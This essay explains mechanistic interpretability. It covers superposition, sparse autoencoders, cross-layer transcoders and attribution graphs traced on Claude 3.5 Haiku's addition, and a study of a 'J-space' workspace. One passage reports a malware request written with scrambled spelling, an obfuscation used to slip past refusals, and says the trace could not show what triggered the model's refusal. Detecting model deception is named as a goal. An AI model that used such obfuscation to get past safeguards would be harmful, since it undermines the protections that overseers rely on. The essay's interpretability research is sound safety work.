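# How low-level mechanisms explain high-level behaviour in neural networks

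## Why a complete record of the computation is not yet an explanation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers that determine this arithmetic, called weights or parameters, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that examines the inside of trained networks to find out what they have learned. Its aim is to explain how billions of numbers produce a system that translates, writes code or declines a request.

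In one sense the explanation already exists, because anyone who has a language model's weights can log every step of its computation. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token, plus some more to compare the token with earlier text. The log of all these operations, which this section calls the full trace, is exact and ends with the output.

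A full trace of the computation is also useless to a reader. It has 140 billion lines, which would take more than four thousand years to read at one line per second. Each line is a product or a sum, and nothing marks the lines that mattered for the answer. The trace for one question doesn't show what happens when somebody rewords the question, which takes a new trace of the same length. Researchers agree that something shorter should stand in for the full trace, but they disagree about what it should be.

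### The objects between weights and behaviour

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. If it receives 2 and 1 and has weights 3 and −4, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, which is the neuron's activation. Many neurons replace negative totals with zero, so inputs of 1 and 2 would give a total of 3 − 8 = −5 and an activation of 0. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations depend on the input.

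A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation so far, that a network represents in its activations. Early work on image networks suggested that single neurons might represent single properties, such as a vertical edge. More often, a direction in the space of activations seems to represent the property. A layer's activations, listed in order, are the coordinates of a point in this space, and a direction is a fixed ratio among them. If two neurons rise in the ratio two to one whenever the text is French, the direction (2, 1) represents the feature "French text". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" for whatever represents the property, so "a curve feature" can mean either the property of being a curve or the neuron that responds to curves.

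A network that represents features as directions can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. In a toy example, two neurons that can take negative values store three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. To read out a feature, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction, add the products, and replace a negative sum with zero.

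| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is perfect when only one feature is present. When two are present, it returns the right two at half strength, and when all three are present, it returns nothing. Representing three features with two neurons therefore works well when features are rare, as most properties of text are. But it makes the network harder to explain. Neuron 1's activation changes with all three features and neuron 2's with two of them, so a neuron-by-neuron description will list unrelated features together.

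A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. To find one, researchers look for what *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a minimal part of the model's computational graph responsible for a specific behaviour. For example, a competent model continues "When Priya and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" with "Priya". Researchers have traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) breaks the work into duplicate-token detection, subject inhibition and name moving. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the name that remains.

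Finding the information in the activations is weak evidence that the heads really do this, because a network can hold information that no later step uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. A stronger test is an intervention, which sets an internal variable to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. The value may be zero or an average (ablation), a value recorded on another input (patching), or the original value shifted along a feature's direction (steering). For the sentence above, one could record the activations of the duplicate-detecting heads on a version in which Priya does the giving, and patch them into the original run. If the account of the circuit is right, the model should shift towards "Tom".

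Even a clear result from an intervention can mislead, because the rest of the system reacts to the change. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so the head may look less important than it was. An intervention can also make a component look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing had also upset circuits downstream. An intervention can therefore show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component does.

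### Two things people mean by "level"

Neurons, circuits and behaviour sound like rungs on one ladder. They are not quite, because talk of "levels" mixes two ideas.

Philosophers of mechanism such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by finding the parts whose organised activity produces it, and that each part can in turn become a phenomenon to explain. Williams and colleagues give the example of a nerve cell that fires. In an account of a brain region, firing is a simple activity of a component, but it can itself be explained by a smaller mechanism of ion channels that open and close. On this view, no level is uniquely mechanistic. However, a list of parts is never enough to explain the whole. Robertson and Wilson (2024) point out in their *Introduction* to *Levels of Explanation* that nearly all of an atom's interesting chemistry comes from the balance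 of interactions among its constituents.

In his book *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels: the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. The levels are not based on size. A till adds up prices (task) by adding digits from the right and carrying (algorithm) on a chip or a set of gears (implementation). In the example of Priya and Tom, the task is to name the recipient; the algorithm is to find the names, strike out the repeated one and copy the other; the implementation is these particular heads and their weights.

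Grouping attention heads into layers and layers into a network gives larger components, but it doesn't identify the algorithm they implement. Different components can also implement the same algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components implementing it changed. An explanation based on the algorithm would have remained accurate after one based on specific components had become outdated.

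A level can be defined loosely enough to cover both ideas, as a way of describing a network with its own objects and regularities. A cross-level explanation uses objects and mechanisms at a lower level to account for something described at a higher one. Among the sceptics about levels whom Robertson and Wilson discuss, Markus Eronen would replace levels with the plainer notions of scale and composition, and Angela Potochnik rejects the whole framework. They have a point about networks, because "low-level" can mean small, near the input, or close to the hardware, and authors do not always make clear which.

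### What emergence does and does not deny

If arithmetic fixes everything a network does, higher-level descriptions may seem necessary only because people cannot read a record of 140 billion lines. Physicists have argued over the same idea. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) fully accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who has those laws can reconstruct the world from them.

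The first example in Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. Quantum mechanics treats the pyramid and its mirror image alike, and the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody has observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of some 40 atoms never flips, so its handedness is stable even though the underlying laws don't distinguish left from right. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but the description a chemist can use changes with their size.

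Anderson noted that physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, for 30 years before anyone did. This is a closer parallel to neural networks, because a researcher who has a model's weights is in a similar position. Anderson still thought it was fruitful to analyse behaviour into its parts, though he expected that working up from the parts to the behaviour would be nearly impossible. He thought that without an analysis of superconductivity, Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered the quantum effect named after him.

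In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. His standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Under these rules, a pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino spreads outwards and scatters debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, within a region of 51 by 109 cells.

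Bedau's claim is about which derivations exist, not which ones people have discovered. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate. He adds that derivations by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey, and that they can hide simpler large-scale explanations that would also hold for other starting conditions. Both points apply directly to the full trace. Watching many runs does give laws of a sort. For example, one can measure the probability that a random grid soon produces a glider (a small pattern that travels across the grid) without knowing why it has that value. Much of what people know about language models, from benchmark scores to refusal rates, is of this kind.

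Bedau counts behaviour as weakly emergent if it can be derived by simulation and there is no shortcut. Running a language model is a simulation in his sense, but whether its behaviour has a shortcut is mostly an open question. Where the name circuit is right, it provides one, because a reader can use it to predict "Priya" without multiplying anything. Other behaviours may have no shortcut, or may have one with more steps than any person could follow (a borderline case that Bedau mentions and sets aside). Neither Bedau nor Anderson denies that the parts explain the whole in principle, but both describe why that explanation may be unobtainable in practice, or unhelpful once obtained.

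### When a shorter description counts

Bedau's condition for weak emergence is that a system's large-scale states can be derived from its low-level ones only by simulation. This condition is too broad by itself, because a meaningless jumble of cells may also require simulation. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain therefore also requires the large-scale states to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that a description shorter than the states themselves can reproduce them.

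In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a similar requirement the core of their criterion for emergence. They argue that any claim of emergence needs at least a coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with fewer summary variables by a fixed rule, and a resulting compressed description that still predicts the system's behaviour. They give the example of a fluid. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics predicts the flow using only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

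One can write the idea down. Let $x$ be the detailed state of a system, $f$ the rule that takes it to the next state, $\pi$ the coarse-graining, and $g$ a shorter rule that works on the summary. The summary is good enough when

$$\pi(f(x)) \approx g(\pi(x))$$

for the states of interest. On the left, someone runs the full system and then summarises. On the right, they summarise first and use only the short rule. If the two agree, they can throw $x$ away, and the summary "screens off" the detail.

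The criterion requires a description that is not only coarser than the full trace but also short and useful for prediction. Robertson and Wilson observe that dropping decimal places gives a coarser but unenlightening description. Doing this to the full trace still leaves 140 billion lines. The average activation of each layer is a short summary, but it would hardly help predict the next token. The criterion does not require surprise. Much of the literature on language models uses the term "emergent abilities" for sudden jumps in performance as models grow, but Krakauer and colleagues object that a jump by itself does not show any new organisation inside the network.

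They also explain why the fluid may be a misleading model for what researchers can hope for. Gases and fluids are "knowledge-out" systems, in which complex behaviour arises from many simple, nearly identical parts following simple rules. Brains, economies and trained networks are "knowledge-in" systems, which take on the complexity of their environment as learning or evolution adjusts their parts individually.

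A neural network is harder to summarise than a gas. Swapping two molecules of the same gas changes nothing, so averages over molecules lose little, and physicists have systematic methods, such as renormalisation, for working out which details stop mattering at larger scales. In a network, the output may well change if two weights are swapped. The weights also hold specific details learned in training. A model that can recite a poem must store that poem somehow, and no summary that leaves the poem out will predict the recitation. In the extreme case that Krakauer and colleagues consider, a system acquires an internal variable for every variable in its environment, so there is no coarse-grained model inside it to find. They quote researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, who concluded that a faithful description of such a model's mechanisms apparently requires an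 "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

This does not rule out good summaries. Flocks of birds are also knowledge-in systems, since every bird is a product of evolution, yet a few rules about separation, alignment and cohesion describe how they move. But we can't assume that a network is like a flock. A transformer (the usual architecture of language models) trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello contained a representation of the board, which looks like the sort of compact internal model that the criterion requires. A later study described the same internals as a large "bag of heuristics". The network makes the same moves under either description, so we have to examine its internals, not just its behaviour, to choose between them.

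An explanation of a network must therefore be both true of the network and short enough to use. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes the computation the network actually performs. The full trace is perfectly faithful, but nobody can use it. The statement "The model has learned the statistics of its training text" is easy to use, but it fits almost any computation the model might perform. Explanations with a limited scope fall between these extremes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, defines a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns a particular behaviour over a particular distribution of examples, predicts new examples and stands up to interventions. How short an explanation must be depends on its purpose, such as controlling outputs, predicting how a model will generalise or detecting deception. The account of the name circuit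 fits into one sentence, but it covers only one sentence pattern. Nobody yet knows whether any comparably short explanation is true of how a 70-billion-parameter model writes a letter of condolence.

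## Building upward from features and circuits

One way to find a short, true explanation is to start with pieces of the network small enough to check and build larger explanations from them. Chris Olah and his collaborators have worked this way since about 2020, first on image networks at OpenAI and later on language models at Anthropic. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims in *Zoom In*: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and noted that his third was badly wrong.

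### Why start with the smallest parts

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) grants that single neurons are an odd place to start when investigating whether a model will lie, but defends the choice with an example about dogs.

A common way to test whether a layer of an image classifier detects dog heads is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's activations whether the picture contains a dog's head. Suppose the layer only has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and the network combines these into a dog's head one layer later. The probe can still predict dog heads very accurately by combining the detectors' outputs itself, which would lead us to conclude wrongly that the layer has a dog-head detector.

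To find the mistake, we have to look at how the weights build the real dog detector in the next layer out of its parts. More photographs would not reveal the mistake, because the probe is accurate. An intervention might not reveal it either, because shifting the layer's activations along the probe's direction increases snout, fur and eyes together, and the real dog detector then responds just as our mistaken theory predicts.

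Olah thinks this happens all the time, because a large network contains a lot of computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis. He therefore wants it to be possible, with enough effort, to reduce claims about behaviour to claims about circuits. Claims about a small enough circuit can be checked by mathematical reasoning. He calls this an "epistemic foundation", but he doesn't expect researchers to work at that level all the time. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms and programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but both can fall back on them to settle a dispute.

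The curve detectors in *Zoom In* show what such checking involves. Olah and his co-authors studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. They generated images that maximised each neuron's activation, and these images contained curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until it stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. In the weights, they found that simpler curve detectors excite the neuron when they lie along the arc it detects, and that the neurons receiving its output detect things like circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to their theory, and the handmade detectors largely reproduced the behaviour of the originals.

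This is unusually good evidence, though Olah and colleagues admit that they could not account for many of the smaller weights and that the neurons might occasionally fire for something else. But the evidence is about detecting curves, which is much simpler than lying. Researchers hope to break claims about lying down into claims about circuits, but they have not yet shown that this can be done.

### The structures that might make it manageable

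A verified list of every feature in a language model could run to many millions of entries, which would make it nearly as hard to use as the full trace. Building upward therefore works only if the features have some organisation of their own. Olah describes several kinds of organisation, mostly from image networks.

A feature family is a set of features that differ in one or more variables. Curve detectors form a family that varies in orientation, and the circuits behind them vary in the same way, so anyone who understands one circuit more or less understands them all. Language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y", a family with two variables. Olah compares this to a database, which can be huge and still make sense because its entries follow a scheme. He uses "motif" for a small pattern of connections that recurs within one network, such as the curve circuit, which appears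 in rotated copies.

Branch specialisation is a larger-scale structure. When designers split some layers of an image network into parallel branches, related features gather in the same branch, a little like brain regions. The effect breaks down in later layers, which Olah attributes to superposition. More encouragingly, a small experiment found that a similar grouping had formed without design in the weights of a network with no branches.

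Universality is the claim that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. Work on one model would then carry over to the next. If the claim is mostly false, researchers will have to focus on a few important models and redo much of their work when developers replace them.

Olah also hopes that small-scale findings will explain large-scale regularities and their exceptions, as molecular physics explains why the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses. His main example is induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences and can cause a visible bump in a language model's training curve. He calls nearly everything in the essay extremely speculative and says that superposition has made comparable structures much harder to find in language models. His colleagues tackled that problem next.

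### How to undo superposition

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so we learn very little from reading it.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations in terms of a larger set of features. If $x$ is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder computes

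$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ has one entry per feature and is usually far longer than $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

in which the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many features. Researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets the balance.

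The toy example with three features in two neurons shows why the second term matters. The directions A, B and C add up to zero, so the activations that A produces alone, (1, 0), also equal 2A + B + C. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the entries sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so training favours the first. This is the right answer if features really are rare. Without that assumption, the method could not distinguish A alone from 2A + B + C.

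Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders had been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. They also list defects, such as features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training begins from a different random start.

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how the network turns them into the features at the next point. For this, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same design but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

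### Tracing a single prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build what they call attribution graphs. A transformer alternates attention heads with blocks of neurons known as multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. For each token, all of them read from and add to one long running list of numbers, the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues left the attention heads alone and trained a replacement for the MLPs:

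$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the features' activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The sum lets a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and every later one, hence the name cross-layer transcoder. The paper's largest, for Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

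Letting each transcoder feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders moved them all to the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model does build up "Copenhagen" step by step, the graph doesn't show those steps.

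Next, Ameisen and colleagues fix a prompt and build a version of the replacement that is valid only for that prompt. They freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that keep the residual stream in range, using the values from the original run. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, they add the difference back as an "error node". The result reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

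Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its effect on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them through attention heads and the residual stream. The effects arriving at a feature sum to its activation before the threshold. So every feature's activation has an exact breakdown into contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors.

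Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of these connections. To prune it, the authors take the absolute size of each connection and rescale so that the inputs to every node sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled connections, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

Researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 connections, and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%.

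Researchers then label the features by hand, reading the texts that activate them, and merge related ones into "supernodes". For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters on this prompt, so the researchers treat them as one. To test the resulting diagram, they reverse the sign of a supernode's activations in the original model and check whether the activations of downstream supernodes fall as the diagram's arrows indicate. They keep the attention patterns frozen during this test too.

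### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Addition is a good test because researchers can record each feature's activation on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, instead of guessing its meaning from snippets of text.

Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel routes. One handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Other routes handle rough size. Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums around 92. The routes meet near the end of the network, where "around 92" and "ends in 5" together give 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

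The combination features look redundant. Why doesn't "ends in 6" feed straight into "the sum ends in 5"? The reason is in the arithmetic of a single feature. Before the threshold, its input is a contribution $g$ from the first number plus a contribution $h$ from the second, so

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)].$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the brackets on the left of the equation. At least one bracket on the right must then be above the threshold too, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Since no feature can get from two numbers to their sum in one step, the network needs an intermediate step. This example shows the approach at its best, because a fact about single units explains why the algorithm has the steps it has.

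Interventions supported the separation of the two routes. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number disrupted the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did the reverse. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91. Adding 9 + 9 would explain the final 8 in the first answer, but by the same reasoning the second should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The authors warn against reading much into such numbers, and I trust the evidence for two routes much more than the 9 + 9 explanation.

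Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that Nikankin and colleagues had already described the model's arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". The graph adds the connections between the heuristics. It also showed how unreliable the feature labels are. When the team had only text snippets to work from, they at first thought the "6 plus 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5". They wonder how much worse the mislabelling must be for dozens of slightly different refusal features, where nobody can plot all the possible inputs.

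### How much of the model the graphs capture

When the replacement model runs without error correction, its mistakes build up from layer to layer. On an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

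The errors also turn up in the graphs. In one example graph for the small model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the tokens of the prompt. The remainder began at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Pruning adds to the loss. For one acronym prompt, the authors scored graphs by how much of the input to the important nodes they accounted for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
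| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes, but that graph leaves out over two fifths of what it should explain.

Interventions give mixed evidence that the replacement model works in the same way as the original. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Making the same change in both models produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew with every layer, and the sizes of the effects were sometimes badly wrong, so the graphs are a poor guide to a feature's effects many layers later.

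In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are therefore selected from the successes.

Many of the failures come from freezing attention patterns. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but this is unhelpful because it doesn't show how the model selected that token to attend to, which older work on induction heads had already explained. Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces "B" to the B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

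Tracing fails on other prompts because the features are missing. In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Sometimes the crucial feature is inactive. Haiku has features for "can't answer" that turn off when it recognises a name. Because a graph shows only active features by default, researchers found these by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin.

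### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains what a model does on a single input. We can't infer from the graph for 36 + 59 alone what happens with 47 + 28. Ameisen and colleagues ultimately want a set of units and connections that mean the same thing on every input, and they acknowledge that the present graphs fall short of this.

Supernodes, which are groups of features that a person has chosen to treat as one unit, make this harder. In a test on twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries made the features narrower still. A unit such as "say 'during'" therefore depends on someone's decision to group certain features, and a different prompt may need a different group. Attempts to automate the grouping did not produce a method that covered all the cases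 needed.

This carries some of the same danger as the dog example, because someone with a hypothesis can choose groups that suit it and then find that the groups support it. Interventions offer some protection, but these tests were coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups at once, checked only the direction of the effects, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. I don't think this undermines the addition case, where independent plots of each feature support the labels, but it is a bigger worry for less clearly defined concepts.

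Most of the proposed remedies are technical. Dictionaries that contain both broad and narrow features might remove the need to group features by hand, and training could reward a transcoder for responding to interventions as the original does. AI systems could also do the labelling. Olah takes this option seriously but would prefer an analysis that people can follow, partly because it is awkward to rely on one AI system to audit another when nobody is sure that either is trustworthy.

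There is also a direct way to join up the prompts. The weights between transcoder features don't depend on the input, so in principle one could read a general wiring diagram from them. In practice, millions of features share one residual stream, and almost any two have some weight between them, even if they never activate together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. To filter it out, they multiply the raw weight $V_{s \to t}$ by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

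$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}.$$

This removes many meaningless connections but also some important ones. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a value of zero. The "can't answer" circuit depends on this kind of connection.

For addition, the researchers could use a simpler method, keeping only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, the feature for "ends in 5" receives input from the features for "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and so on. These connections give a general account of part of addition, one that would predict new sums. Outside such narrow domains, they found the general connections mostly hard to understand.

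Other groups can now test this work themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for tracing circuits in models with downloadable weights, and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere.

### A candidate for an organ

Olah's essay quotes a question from the work on branch specialisation: does a neural network have anything like a heart or a respiratory system? In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a candidate in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They borrowed the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared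 workspace that they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations in Claude models that play a similar functional role, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

They began by asking how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged the answer over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

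$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the matrix $J_\ell$ is an average Jacobian, or table of derivatives. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for words gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word on one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. This tool is called the Jacobian lens, and the J-space is the set of activations that one can build from a few of its directions (usually at most 25).

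For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, with everything else left alone, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model seems to use the animal to work out the number, because swapping the animals works only if done earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contains a bit of "6".

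They also tested whether swapping any representation of a spider would work, or only the part in the J-space. They measured the model's representation of a concept without using the lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each separately. The J-space part accounted for only about 6–15% of the variation in these representations.

| What the researchers swapped | Model names the swapped-in item | Two-step answer follows the swap |
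| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the middle column, the model had chosen an item, such as a sport, and a swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. That test is a little circular, because the lens is defined by its effect on words. The two-step column is much less circular and is the best evidence in the paper.

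The J-space also seems to matter for some tasks and not for others. Asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, the model names Gabriel García Márquez. When "Spanish" is swapped for "French" in the J-space, it names Victor Hugo, but if asked to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

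Some results are weaker. A workspace should make one representation available to many processes, so one experiment swapped "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and so on. It made similar swaps among months, animals and number words. The answer followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps between number words failed especially often. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens has the wrong directions for them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token. It shows almost nothing in the first third of the network, which may be due to the model itself or to a defect in the lens.

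There is a separate dispute over whether "global workspace" is the right name. According to the theory, signals in the brain circulate, separate modules compete to enter the workspace, and a sudden "ignition" occurs when one wins. A transformer passes information through its layers only once per token, and Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate modules, but they did find something like ignition. When they fed the model a blend of two country names, early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations jumped to one country or the other. They leave open whether this is the same phenomenon as ignition in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, discuss the comparison in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had several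 exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic during the research, and some of the findings answer their questions. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The J-space result is encouraging for Olah's programme because the J-space holds across prompts, predicts the outcome of interventions, and can be described in a paragraph, which no attribution graph can outside arithmetic. The result is also slightly awkward, because the researchers did not build the J-space up from circuits. They started with a theory about brains and a tool that averages over everything between a middle layer and the output. This is close to the top-down search that Olah warned about, though with far better controls than a probe. They do report that lens directions connect to the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, both upstream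 and downstream. The reduction Olah wants would also identify the circuits that write "spider" into the J-space and those that read it to count the legs.

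## Starting from the higher level

Some researchers think that work on neural networks should usually begin at the higher level, as the J-space study did. They look for explanations directly in a network's representations (patterns of activation that stand for something), its dispositions (what it tends to do in given circumstances) and its behaviour. They expect that an explanation can leave out most facts about neurons and weights. Philosophers of mind made the same case decades before language models existed.

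### A square peg and a scarlet triangle

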